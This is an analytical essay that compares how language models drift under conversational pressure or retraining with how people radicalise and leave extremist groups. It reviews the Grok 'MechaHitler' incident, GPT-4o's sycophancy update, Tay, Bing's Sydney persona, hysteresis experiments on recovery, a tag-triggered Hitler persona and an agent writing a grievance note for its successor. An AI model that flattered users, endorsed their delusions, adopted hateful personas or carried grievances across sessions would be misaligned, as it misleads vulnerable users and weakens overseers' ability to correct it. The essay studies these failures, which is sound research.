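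These patterns mix changes in the user with changes in the chatbot. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to separate them with a statistical model of nearly the same messages. In this model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later ones more likely, and the effect fades over time. The strengths below are in log odds, the scale used in the formula for many-shot prompting, and the half-lives count turns by whoever is influenced:

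| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User's earlier messages on the user | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot's earlier messages on the chatbot | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong effect on the chatbot, but it vanished almost at once. The chatbot's own earlier messages had a weaker effect at first, but it lasted longer and accumulated when delusional replies followed one another. In a typical user's logs, the chatbot had about a 7 percent chance of endorsing a delusion without any such influence (log odds of −2.57). An accumulated influence of 2 in log odds would raise that chance to 36 percent. The chatbot's own messages had at least that much influence on about a quarter of its replies.

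This is the best evidence from real use that a chatbot's answers can sustain a change within a conversation. It fits the Bayesian account of in-context learning. But a conversation that stays on one delusional subject would produce much the same pattern. The labelling may also have strengthened the pattern, because the language model that labelled each message was given the three before it, and a delusional message could have affected how it labelled the next. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they can show only which messages tend to follow which, and that their labels describe the chatbot's output, not its internal state.

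The influence of any single reply also fades. At a half-life of 2.52 turns, only about 6 percent remains after ten more replies. The median conversation in the logs contained 14 messages, and it was mainly the user who connected thousands of separate conversations. One user asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into many new conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot's persona returned only when someone supplied the words again, whereas the user could hold on to a belief between chats.

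### What public incidents can establish

Failures of popular chatbots are better known than any of these studies, but they are weaker evidence. Reporters collect the most shocking replies, and outsiders rarely know how many ordinary ones there were. Nobody has asked the same question many times before and after the change, so there is no clean baseline. The company usually has the records needed to find the cause, but it also has a reputation to protect. These cases can therefore prove that a failure is possible and sometimes show how it happened, but not how common it is, how far the model's dispositions moved, or whether the same exposure would have the same effect again.

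### Grok and the posts it read

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to public posts on the social network X, so other people's posts become part of its context. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler in some replies and called itself "MechaHitler" (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). xAI said that an update to the code around the model, active for 16 hours, had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones (iHeart, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). According to the company, the underlying language model was not the cause.

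In a more detailed statement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), xAI blamed particular lines in Grok's instructions. One told Grok to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its reply. Another told it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI said it had found these lines through experiments, and that they led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

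If this is right, the change came through the context and required both hateful posts and an instruction to match them. This matches Liu and colleagues' experiments, in which harmful documents also had an effect only when paired with an instruction to continue in their style. Nothing in xAI's account suggests a gradual process. The 16 hours were how long the faulty code ran, not how long Grok took to change, and the same instructions applied in every new thread. Those instructions would also explain why, as CBS News reported, Grok sometimes admitted an error and then made further antisemitic comments in the same conversation. To fix the problem, xAI removed the old code and restructured the system.

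The new instructions alone might explain the offensive replies, since a chatbot told to be provocative could produce offensive opinions even in a thread that contained none. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that Musk had announced a significant improvement to Grok a few days earlier. Outsiders cannot check which parts of the system that update changed. The AI Incident Database notes that Grok's replies to the same prompt vary, which makes it hard to trace any one reply to a particular cue. Running the same instructions on threads with and without hateful posts would show whether the posts contributed.

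Grok's explanations are of little use. It called its new name "pure satire", according to NPR, and PolitiFact quotes it blaming "an earlier model iteration", which conflicts with xAI's account. A chatbot asked about its past behaviour writes a plausible answer from its training and context, and it may have no record of the cause.

### GPT-4o and users' ratings

The clearest public case of a change through retraining is the update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that training teaches the model to increase. In a passage highlighted by Willison, OpenAI says it believes the update's changes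 together weakened its primary reward signal.

An invented example shows how a modest change in the rewards can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose an honest correction scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w, the total rewards are:

honest answer: 0.8 + 0.3w

flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.9w

The totals are equal when w is one third. Training favours flattery above that weight and honesty below it, so the ratings can change which answer wins even when they carry less weight than the primary signal.

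The change seemed sudden to users because OpenAI replaced the old version with a new one shaped by many people's ratings. OpenAI completely reversed the change in the weights by restoring the previous version, which it still had. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The ratings may not have been the only cause. The same update included newer training data and changes to memory, and OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. To measure how much each change contributed, the company would have to train versions with and without it and compare them.

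According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, some testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because users in comparison tests liked it. Those tests were unlikely to reveal that the model had become too pleasing because, like the new reward signal, they depended on whether people liked an answer at the time.

The GPT-4o update bears little resemblance to radicalization. Training made the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored well, but no one persuaded it of anything, and it gained no cause or enemy. Repeated retraining could still let small changes add up in the weights, because ratings of each version's answers shape the next version. A company that retrains every few hours, as Cursor has described doing, could repeat this cycle many times in a week. The GPT-4o update was a single release, so it does not show whether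 changes build up this way.

### Two earlier cases: Tay and Bing

Microsoft's Tay is the best-known example of a chatbot that became offensive after interacting with users. Microsoft designed it to learn from its conversations and released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay began posting racist and pro-Nazi messages, and the company took it offline after about 16 hours. Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft's research division, blamed a coordinated attack by users who had exploited a vulnerability.

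Some of Tay's worst posts can be explained without learning, because users could tell it to "repeat after me" and it would copy their words. Microsoft never published enough detail to show how many posts were copies and how many reflected something Tay had stored from earlier conversations. The only fix that worked was to switch Tay off. Tay was also built before the kind of language model in use today, so it provides little evidence about how current assistants change.

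Bing's chatbot, which Microsoft launched in February 2023, is more relevant because it ran on a modern language model from OpenAI. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose of *The New York Times*, it called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke replies outside its intended tone, and that it sometimes reflected the user's tone. On this account, the change came from the context of a single chat and took minutes to hours.

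The subject of the chat may have mattered more than its length. Roose had asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden, darker side of a personality, which is close to asking a model to play a troubled character. Lu and colleagues later found that questions about a model's own nature cause persona drift. The name Sydney was Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot, not a sign of a new identity.

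Microsoft responded by limiting sessions to five questions, after which the user had to start again with an empty context, and later relaxed the limit. A short session contains less text and gives the user less time to lead the chatbot into a role. Even if the strange replies had stopped completely, that would not have shown whether the amount of text or the user's leading had caused them.

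## How people leave extremism, and whether a shifted model recovers

A model returns to its baseline when its context is emptied. Microsoft relied on this when it made Bing's users start a new chat after five questions. People can't be reset this way, and someone who leaves an extremist group still has years of memories, old friends and perhaps the same beliefs. Researchers who study such people therefore treat leaving a group and changing one's mind as separate events, and the same distinction helps in judging whether a model has recovered.

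### Leaving without changing one's mind

Disengagement means no longer taking part in extremist activity, whether or not beliefs change, while deradicalization means giving up the beliefs. Horgan (2008) argued in *Deradicalization or Disengagement?* that counterterrorism programmes needed to distinguish between the two. From 2006 to 2008, he interviewed former members of more than a dozen extremist movements. Almost all had disengaged, but he considered none of them deradicalized. Some had left for a while and then gone back.

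Disengagement can be voluntary, or forced by arrest or expulsion from the group. It can also be partial. A member who has just had children may stop planting bombs but still dig holes for bombs that others plant, and another may switch to the movement's political work.

Horgan also argues that the reasons people join may have little to do with why they stay or why they leave. If he is right, removing the original reason for joining may not lead someone to leave. He describes Renee Garfinkel's interviews with former militants who had turned to working for peace. Their change often depended on a friend or mentor who supported it.

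### Push and pull

The most detailed numbers on why people leave come from memoirs. *Why they leave* (Altier, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) analysed 87 autobiographies, published between 1912 and 2011, by people who had belonged to left-wing, right-wing, nationalist and religious terrorist groups. According to Peace Science Digest's *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations*, the team identified 185 periods of involvement and 170 departures.

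The team sorted the reasons for leaving into push factors, which are bad experiences inside the group, and pull factors, which are attractions outside it. Push factors include burnout and disappointment with the group's strategy, leaders or daily work. Pull factors include a job, marriage, an amnesty or good experiences with moderates. The team then compared people who chose to leave with people who had no choice, such as those who went to prison. Push factors, especially disillusionment and burnout, were more common in voluntary departures, while pull factors had no significant link with the decision to leave.

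According to Altier's 2021 overview, *Returning to the Fight*, loss of faith in the ideology played some role in 29 percent of decisions to leave and a large role in only 16 percent. Most people in the sample therefore left for other reasons, and some may have kept their beliefs. Fear of becoming a victim of violence was among the reasons they gave least often.

The overview also reports that leaders and violent members found it harder to leave than people in supporting roles. Altier attributes this to how much they had already invested and the fewer opportunities they had elsewhere. The first explanation resembles the self-justification that McCauley and Moskalenko see in Milgram's volunteers, but a lack of alternatives would keep people in a group even if they felt no need to justify anything.

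Memoirs are a biased source. People who write them have often had long or prominent careers, and they explain their decisions years later to readers whose opinion they care about. The comparison with forced departures helps, but the study did not follow members who were just as disillusioned and stayed, so it can show what typically comes before a voluntary exit but not how often disillusionment leads to one.

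### How many go back

The same memoirs suggest that many people return to terrorism. In an earlier paper, also called *Returning to the Fight*, Altier and colleagues (2020) found that people returned about as often as ordinary criminals reoffend, except where a whole group had chosen to disarm. Of the 85 people in the sample, 52 (61 percent) went back. Radical beliefs and continuing ties to people involved in terrorism made a return more likely, and getting older made it less likely. After accounting for beliefs and ties, the team found that marriage, children and work did not commonly protect against a return in the short term.

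Court records, by contrast, show that few people convicted of terrorism are convicted of it again. *Recidivism After Terrorism Convictions in Belgium* (Vande Velde and Mine, 2026) followed 407 people convicted of terrorism between 2006 and 2024. Ten of them (2.5 percent) were later convicted of another terrorist offence, and 76 (18.7 percent) of an offence of any kind, most often a traffic violation. Studies in other countries generally find that between 1 and 5 percent are convicted of terrorism again.

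Much of the gap between 61 and 2.5 percent comes from who is in the sample and what counts as a return. People who leave a group after a few months and never go back are unlikely to write a memoir, so memoirs overstate how often people return. Court records understate it, because they miss crimes that nobody detects or prosecutes. Usman Khan, who killed two people near London Bridge in 2019 about a year after his release from prison, would not count as reconvicted, because police shot him dead. The Belgian records also don't show when people were in prison, where they had less opportunity to reoffend, and many of the convictions were recent, which left less time to reoffend.

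These numbers make it hard to tell whether a programme works. Suppose 2.5 percent of convicted terrorists would reoffend without help, and a programme cuts that to 1.25 percent. An experiment would need about 1,800 people in the programme and 1,800 outside it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Belgium convicted only 657 people of terrorism in those 18 years.

### Programmes that help people leave

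Some governments have tried to change beliefs directly. In Yemen, an early programme sent Islamic clerics into prisons to debate jihadists. Other programmes focus on practical matters, such as finding work or repairing family relationships.

Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs*, compared attempts to deradicalize people with attempts to help them disengage and rejoin society. Of 11,836 studies published up to 2019, only 17 evaluated a programme well enough to include. On average, deradicalization was harder to carry out and less effective. The more successful parts of programmes tended to be education, job training and social contact, rather than religious instruction or online arguments against the ideology. A check of studies from 2020 to 2024 produced largely similar results. The team warns that the studies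 have serious weaknesses, and practical help may look better partly because a job is easier to observe than a change of belief.

A stricter review, *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2024), examined programmes that tailor support to each person. It found 47 relevant studies, but none had the comparison group needed to show whether the programmes work. Creating such a group could mean withholding help from people who might be dangerous, which raises ethical and security problems. Researchers also disagree about which outcomes to measure.

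Researchers studying language models can avoid most of these difficulties, because they can try several remedies on identical copies of a conversation and measure the results immediately.

### Withdrawing a false claim

In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on facts. The multiple-choice questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers harder questions from many subjects. One of them asks whether toads are frogs. The correct answer is yes, but the user insists that they are different species. The procedure has four steps:

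1. The model answers the question in an empty context, which gives the clean baseline.
2. In a separate conversation, the user says the answer might be a particular wrong option, then that they are pretty sure, then that it is definitely correct. The model answers after each message.
3. The user withdraws the pressure, first with a mild suggestion to ignore it and then by telling the model to "reset the conversation" and use only factual knowledge.
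4. The model answers again, with the whole conversation still in its context.

Shnaidman read the probability of each option directly from the model, so random word choice does not affect the results. The main measure is the hysteresis gap:

gap = p(wrong answer | after the reset request) − p(wrong answer | clean baseline)

The gap measures how much of the pressure's effect remains after the user stops pressing, while the earlier messages are still in the context.

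The gap can be large, as it was for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. On MMLU-Pro, the model gave the wrong option an average probability of 0.091 at the clean baseline, 0.925 under pressure, and 0.726 after the reset request. The gap between the baseline and the value after the reset request is 0.634, calculated before rounding. The pressure had raised the probability by 0.834, so about three quarters of its effect remained after the user asked the model to ignore it.

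Other models recovered much better, particularly on TruthfulQA:

| Hysteresis gap after a reset request | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.499 | 0.634 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.011 | 0.262 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.037 | 0.272 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.247 | 0.659 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.058 | 0.182 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.481 | 0.734 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.009 | 0.274 |

The number after each name is the model's size in billions of weights. The two smallest models have large gaps on both tests, but size doesn't fully explain the gaps, since Qwen's 14-billion version did no better than its 7-billion one. Llama's negative gap on TruthfulQA means it was less likely to choose the wrong answer after the whole episode than at the start.

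A model's initial accuracy seems to matter a great deal. Shnaidman reports enough detail to calculate the Qwen and Mistral models' accuracy at the clean baseline, which ranged from 27 percent for the smallest Qwen on MMLU-Pro to 76 percent for the largest on TruthfulQA. Across these eight combinations of model and test, higher accuracy went with a smaller gap (a correlation of about −0.89). A model that was mostly guessing had no firm answer to return to. But guessing cannot fully explain the gap, because after the reset the smallest Qwen also gave wrong answers to 79 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions it had originally answered correctly.

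The average gap was 0.303 after pressure but −0.007 when Shnaidman replaced the pressure with neutral messages over the same number of turns, so length was not the cause. The smallest Qwen tended to follow the wrong answer when that answer moved to a different letter, which shows that it was not just repeating a letter.

Mentioning the wrong answer without arguing for it had a smaller effect. The gap was 0.165 when the user said that some people give this answer, and 0.046 when the user quoted it as a claim that should not count as evidence. Shnaidman takes this to mean that exposure alone is not enough. However, these conversations mentioned the answer only once, while the pressure conversations repeated it three times and included the model's own replies, in which it had usually agreed with the user by the end. Shnaidman acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the user's influence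 from the model's tendency to stay consistent with itself. Replacing the model's replies with "Acknowledged", as Li and colleagues did in their study of earlier answers, would help to separate them.

### Asking the model to forget, or removing the text

Shnaidman then compared several remedies. A combination of model and test counted as restored only if it met five conditions, including a gap of at most 0.025 in either direction and accuracy at most one percentage point below the clean baseline.

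| Remedy | Pressure still in the context? | Restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for a reset | Yes | 2 |
| User admits the claim was wrong | Yes | 2 |
| System instructions say to ignore it | Yes | 2 |
| Model told to check its answer | Yes | 3 |
| Neutral summary replaces the conversation | No | 11 |
| Software rebuilds the question and known facts | No | 12 |
| Only the final reset request remains | No | 14 |
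| Conversation deleted | No | 14 |

The striking contrast between the top and bottom halves is exaggerated in some ways. The strict standard does not show partial recovery, and it counts Llama's improvement on TruthfulQA as a failure. Models that had to check their answer also had to reply at once with a single letter, so they could not check it in writing. A model that reasons before answering might do much better.

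Deleting the text was certain to work, because it gives the model the same prompt as the clean baseline. Deletion is a useful check that the text causes the effect, but it doesn't measure how firmly a model holds a view while the text is there.

The result for summaries is also less encouraging for real systems than it looks, because Shnaidman used the same prepared summary for every conversation. It said that the user and model had discussed some answers and that no claim by the user counted as verified, and it left out the wrong answer. In a real compaction, a model writes the summary, and it could easily write that the user and assistant had agreed toads are not frogs. The neutral summary failed to restore three combinations, probably because of its wording, since the false claim was gone.

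Shnaidman tested partial removal on five combinations with large gaps, deleting the pressure one message at a time, starting with the strongest. The average gap was 0.462 with all three messages and 0.408 without the strongest. With only the mildest message, which suggested that the answer might be X, a wrong option, the gap was still 0.278. Without any pressure, it was 0.001. The mildest message alone produced about 60 percent of the full gap, which fits the pattern in most of the conversation experiments, where models shift early and later exposure adds less. Five combinations are too few for precise estimates, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap with only the mildest message runs from 0.151 to 0.404.

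### New evidence can outweigh the old conversation

Deleting a conversation also deletes any useful information in it, such as a patient's symptoms or a client's budget. Shnaidman therefore tested whether a model could recover with the conversation intact if the user added trusted evidence. Across all 14 combinations, accuracy was 36.8 percent after an ordinary reset request and 92.9 percent after the user added trusted evidence. The share of questions on which the model chose the user's wrong answer fell from 41.2 to 4.3 percent.

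The evidence came from the tests' own reference answers, so it more or less gave the solution away. It also raised the models' accuracy well above the clean baseline, which averaged only about 51 percent and never exceeded 76 percent in the eight combinations where it can be worked out. The evidence gave the models a better reason to change their answers rather than returning them to what they would have said originally.

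Even so, the result counts against the idea that pressure had left the models unable to change position. They changed their answers readily when someone supplied good evidence, although simply asking them to forget had often failed. On Bigelow and colleagues' account, we would expect this if the old messages and the new evidence both simply count as evidence. Programmes that argue against an extremist ideology have had weak results, which suggests that people in extremist groups respond differently. But the comparison is not fair, because a dispute about how to interpret scripture has no agreed answer to check against.

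### Why a withdrawn statement keeps its influence

Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, studied what happens inside models to information that a user later changes. In the conversations they used, a model helps a user search a database, for example for a restaurant or hotel. The user might ask for a cheap restaurant and later decide on an expensive one. In eight open models, the researchers could still identify the old choice from the activations at the place where the user had first stated it, with 87 to 90 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

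This is because later words cannot change the activations at earlier positions in these models. A correction adds to the conversation without overwriting what it corrects, so the model has to infer each time which statement is current.

Dokme and Heck tested whether the original statement still affected the model's choice by stopping the model from attending to it. They used pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the ending confirmed the original value or replaced it. They measured support for the original value as its log probability minus the alternative's. Blocking the original statement lowered this support by an average of 14.66 when the value was still current and by 6.31 when the user had replaced it.

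By this measure, a replaced statement kept about 43 percent of its influence. The models took the correction into account, but a difference of 6.31 still changes the odds between the two values by a factor of about 550. Some effect is unavoidable, because a model is unlikely to produce a value it has not seen. A more informative measure is how often a model picked the right value in both versions of a conversation, which ranged from 3 percent of pairs for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 72 percent for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Large models may therefore be much better at acting on a correction.

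The old statement also regained influence as the conversation continued. Immediately after a change, all eight models depended more on the new statement than on the old one. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference and the other four depended more on the old one. This does not necessarily mean the models relapsed, because the measurement covers only the original statements. A model may rely less on the first mention of the new value because someone has since repeated it.

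### What recovery tests on values would need

These experiments concern facts and bookings, mostly in small open models, and values could recover more or less easily. The link between prior knowledge and recovery suggests that a firmly trained disposition, such as refusing to help with a poisoning, might return quickly once the pressure stops, while a loosely held opinion about street artists might not. Values also can't be checked against a set of correct answers, so nobody can supply the kind of trusted evidence that worked so well on facts.

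Studies of newer models have tested related kinds of recovery. Ding and colleagues used a short reminder to restore coding agents' usual speaking style, and Lu and colleagues reduced harmful answers by keeping a model's activations near its default persona. In the investment experiments by Menon and colleagues, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to its assigned goal after a long history of pursuing another. These studies measured speaking style, harmful answers and assigned goals, which are not the same as a shift in moral or political views after long reading.

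Shnaidman's method would be easy to adapt to test recovery. Grok 4 changed many of its policy answers after reading *The Conservative Mind*. Researchers could ask the same questions before the model reads the book, after it reads the book, and again after a user tells it to set the book aside. If support for a policy fell from 70 percent to 30 percent after the book and rose to 50 percent after the request, it would still be 20 points below the baseline, and half of the shift would remain.

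A second version could replace the request with several hours of unrelated work and leave the book in the context. If the shift faded and did not return, ordinary tasks would be enough to restore the model. If it faded but came back whenever someone mentioned politics, the model would more closely resemble Horgan's interviewees, whose behaviour had changed while their views had not. Berczi and colleagues found something similar in their experiment with formatting tags, where a model seemed normal until a tagged question brought back the Hitler persona.

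### Leaving a group and deleting a context

Removing text from a model's context is similar to taking a person out of an extremist environment. Both cut off a source of influence, and both can work without persuasion. The similarity is closest when some of the influence remains. Former extremists who keep their friends in the movement are more likely to return to it, and models kept much of the shift when a single weak suggestion stayed in their context.

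Horgan's interviewees had stopped taking part in extremism but still held their beliefs, because their memories and convictions did not depend on being with the group. But if a model has fixed weights and no saved notes, deleting the context removes both the shifted behaviour and any disposition behind it, so the distinction between disengagement and deradicalization disappears.

People and models also differ in what ends the influence. In the memoirs, people mostly left because the group disappointed them. None of the models in these tests began to reject a false claim after hearing it repeatedly, or because the user had misled them before. Someone else removed the text or told them to ignore it, which is more like leaving a group because of an arrest than because of a change of mind.

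Assigned characters gradually faded in long conversations, which is the closest thing to a shifted model recovering by itself. They faded faster during everyday requests than during interviews with the character. Similarly, Horgan describes group members whose original role gives way as other activities take up more of their time, and exit programmes seem to do better with jobs and education than with debate. But the resemblance may be superficial. A new job can change whom people see, what they have to lose and how they think of themselves, while everyday requests probably just give a model more examples of its ordinary manner.

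Saved notes, like human memories, can preserve an influence after a conversation ends. If an agent writes down a grievance, as Gemini did when it told its successor to remember having no voice, deleting the conversation doesn't remove the influence, because every new session that reads the note starts with some of it. The agent could show no sign of the shift for weeks, then show it again when a task made the note relevant. Notes are still easier to deal with than human memories, because people can read them, remove a sentence and test the agent with and without it. But it is hard to know which sentence to remove, because a complaint may also contain useful advice.

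Retraining would weaken the difference further. If a company trained a model on conversations in which it had shifted, the change could become part of the weights, and an empty context would no longer undo it. The hysteresis gap could also be zero despite this change. Suppose the original model gives an extreme answer 10 percent of the time and the retrained one does so 30 percent of the time, even in an empty context. After any exposure and deletion, the retrained model returns to 30 percent, so its gap is zero, although it has moved 20 percentage points from the original. To detect that shift, researchers would have to compare the retrained model with the earlier version. Companies can keep the earlier version and restore it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but there is no earlier copy of a person who joined an extremist group.
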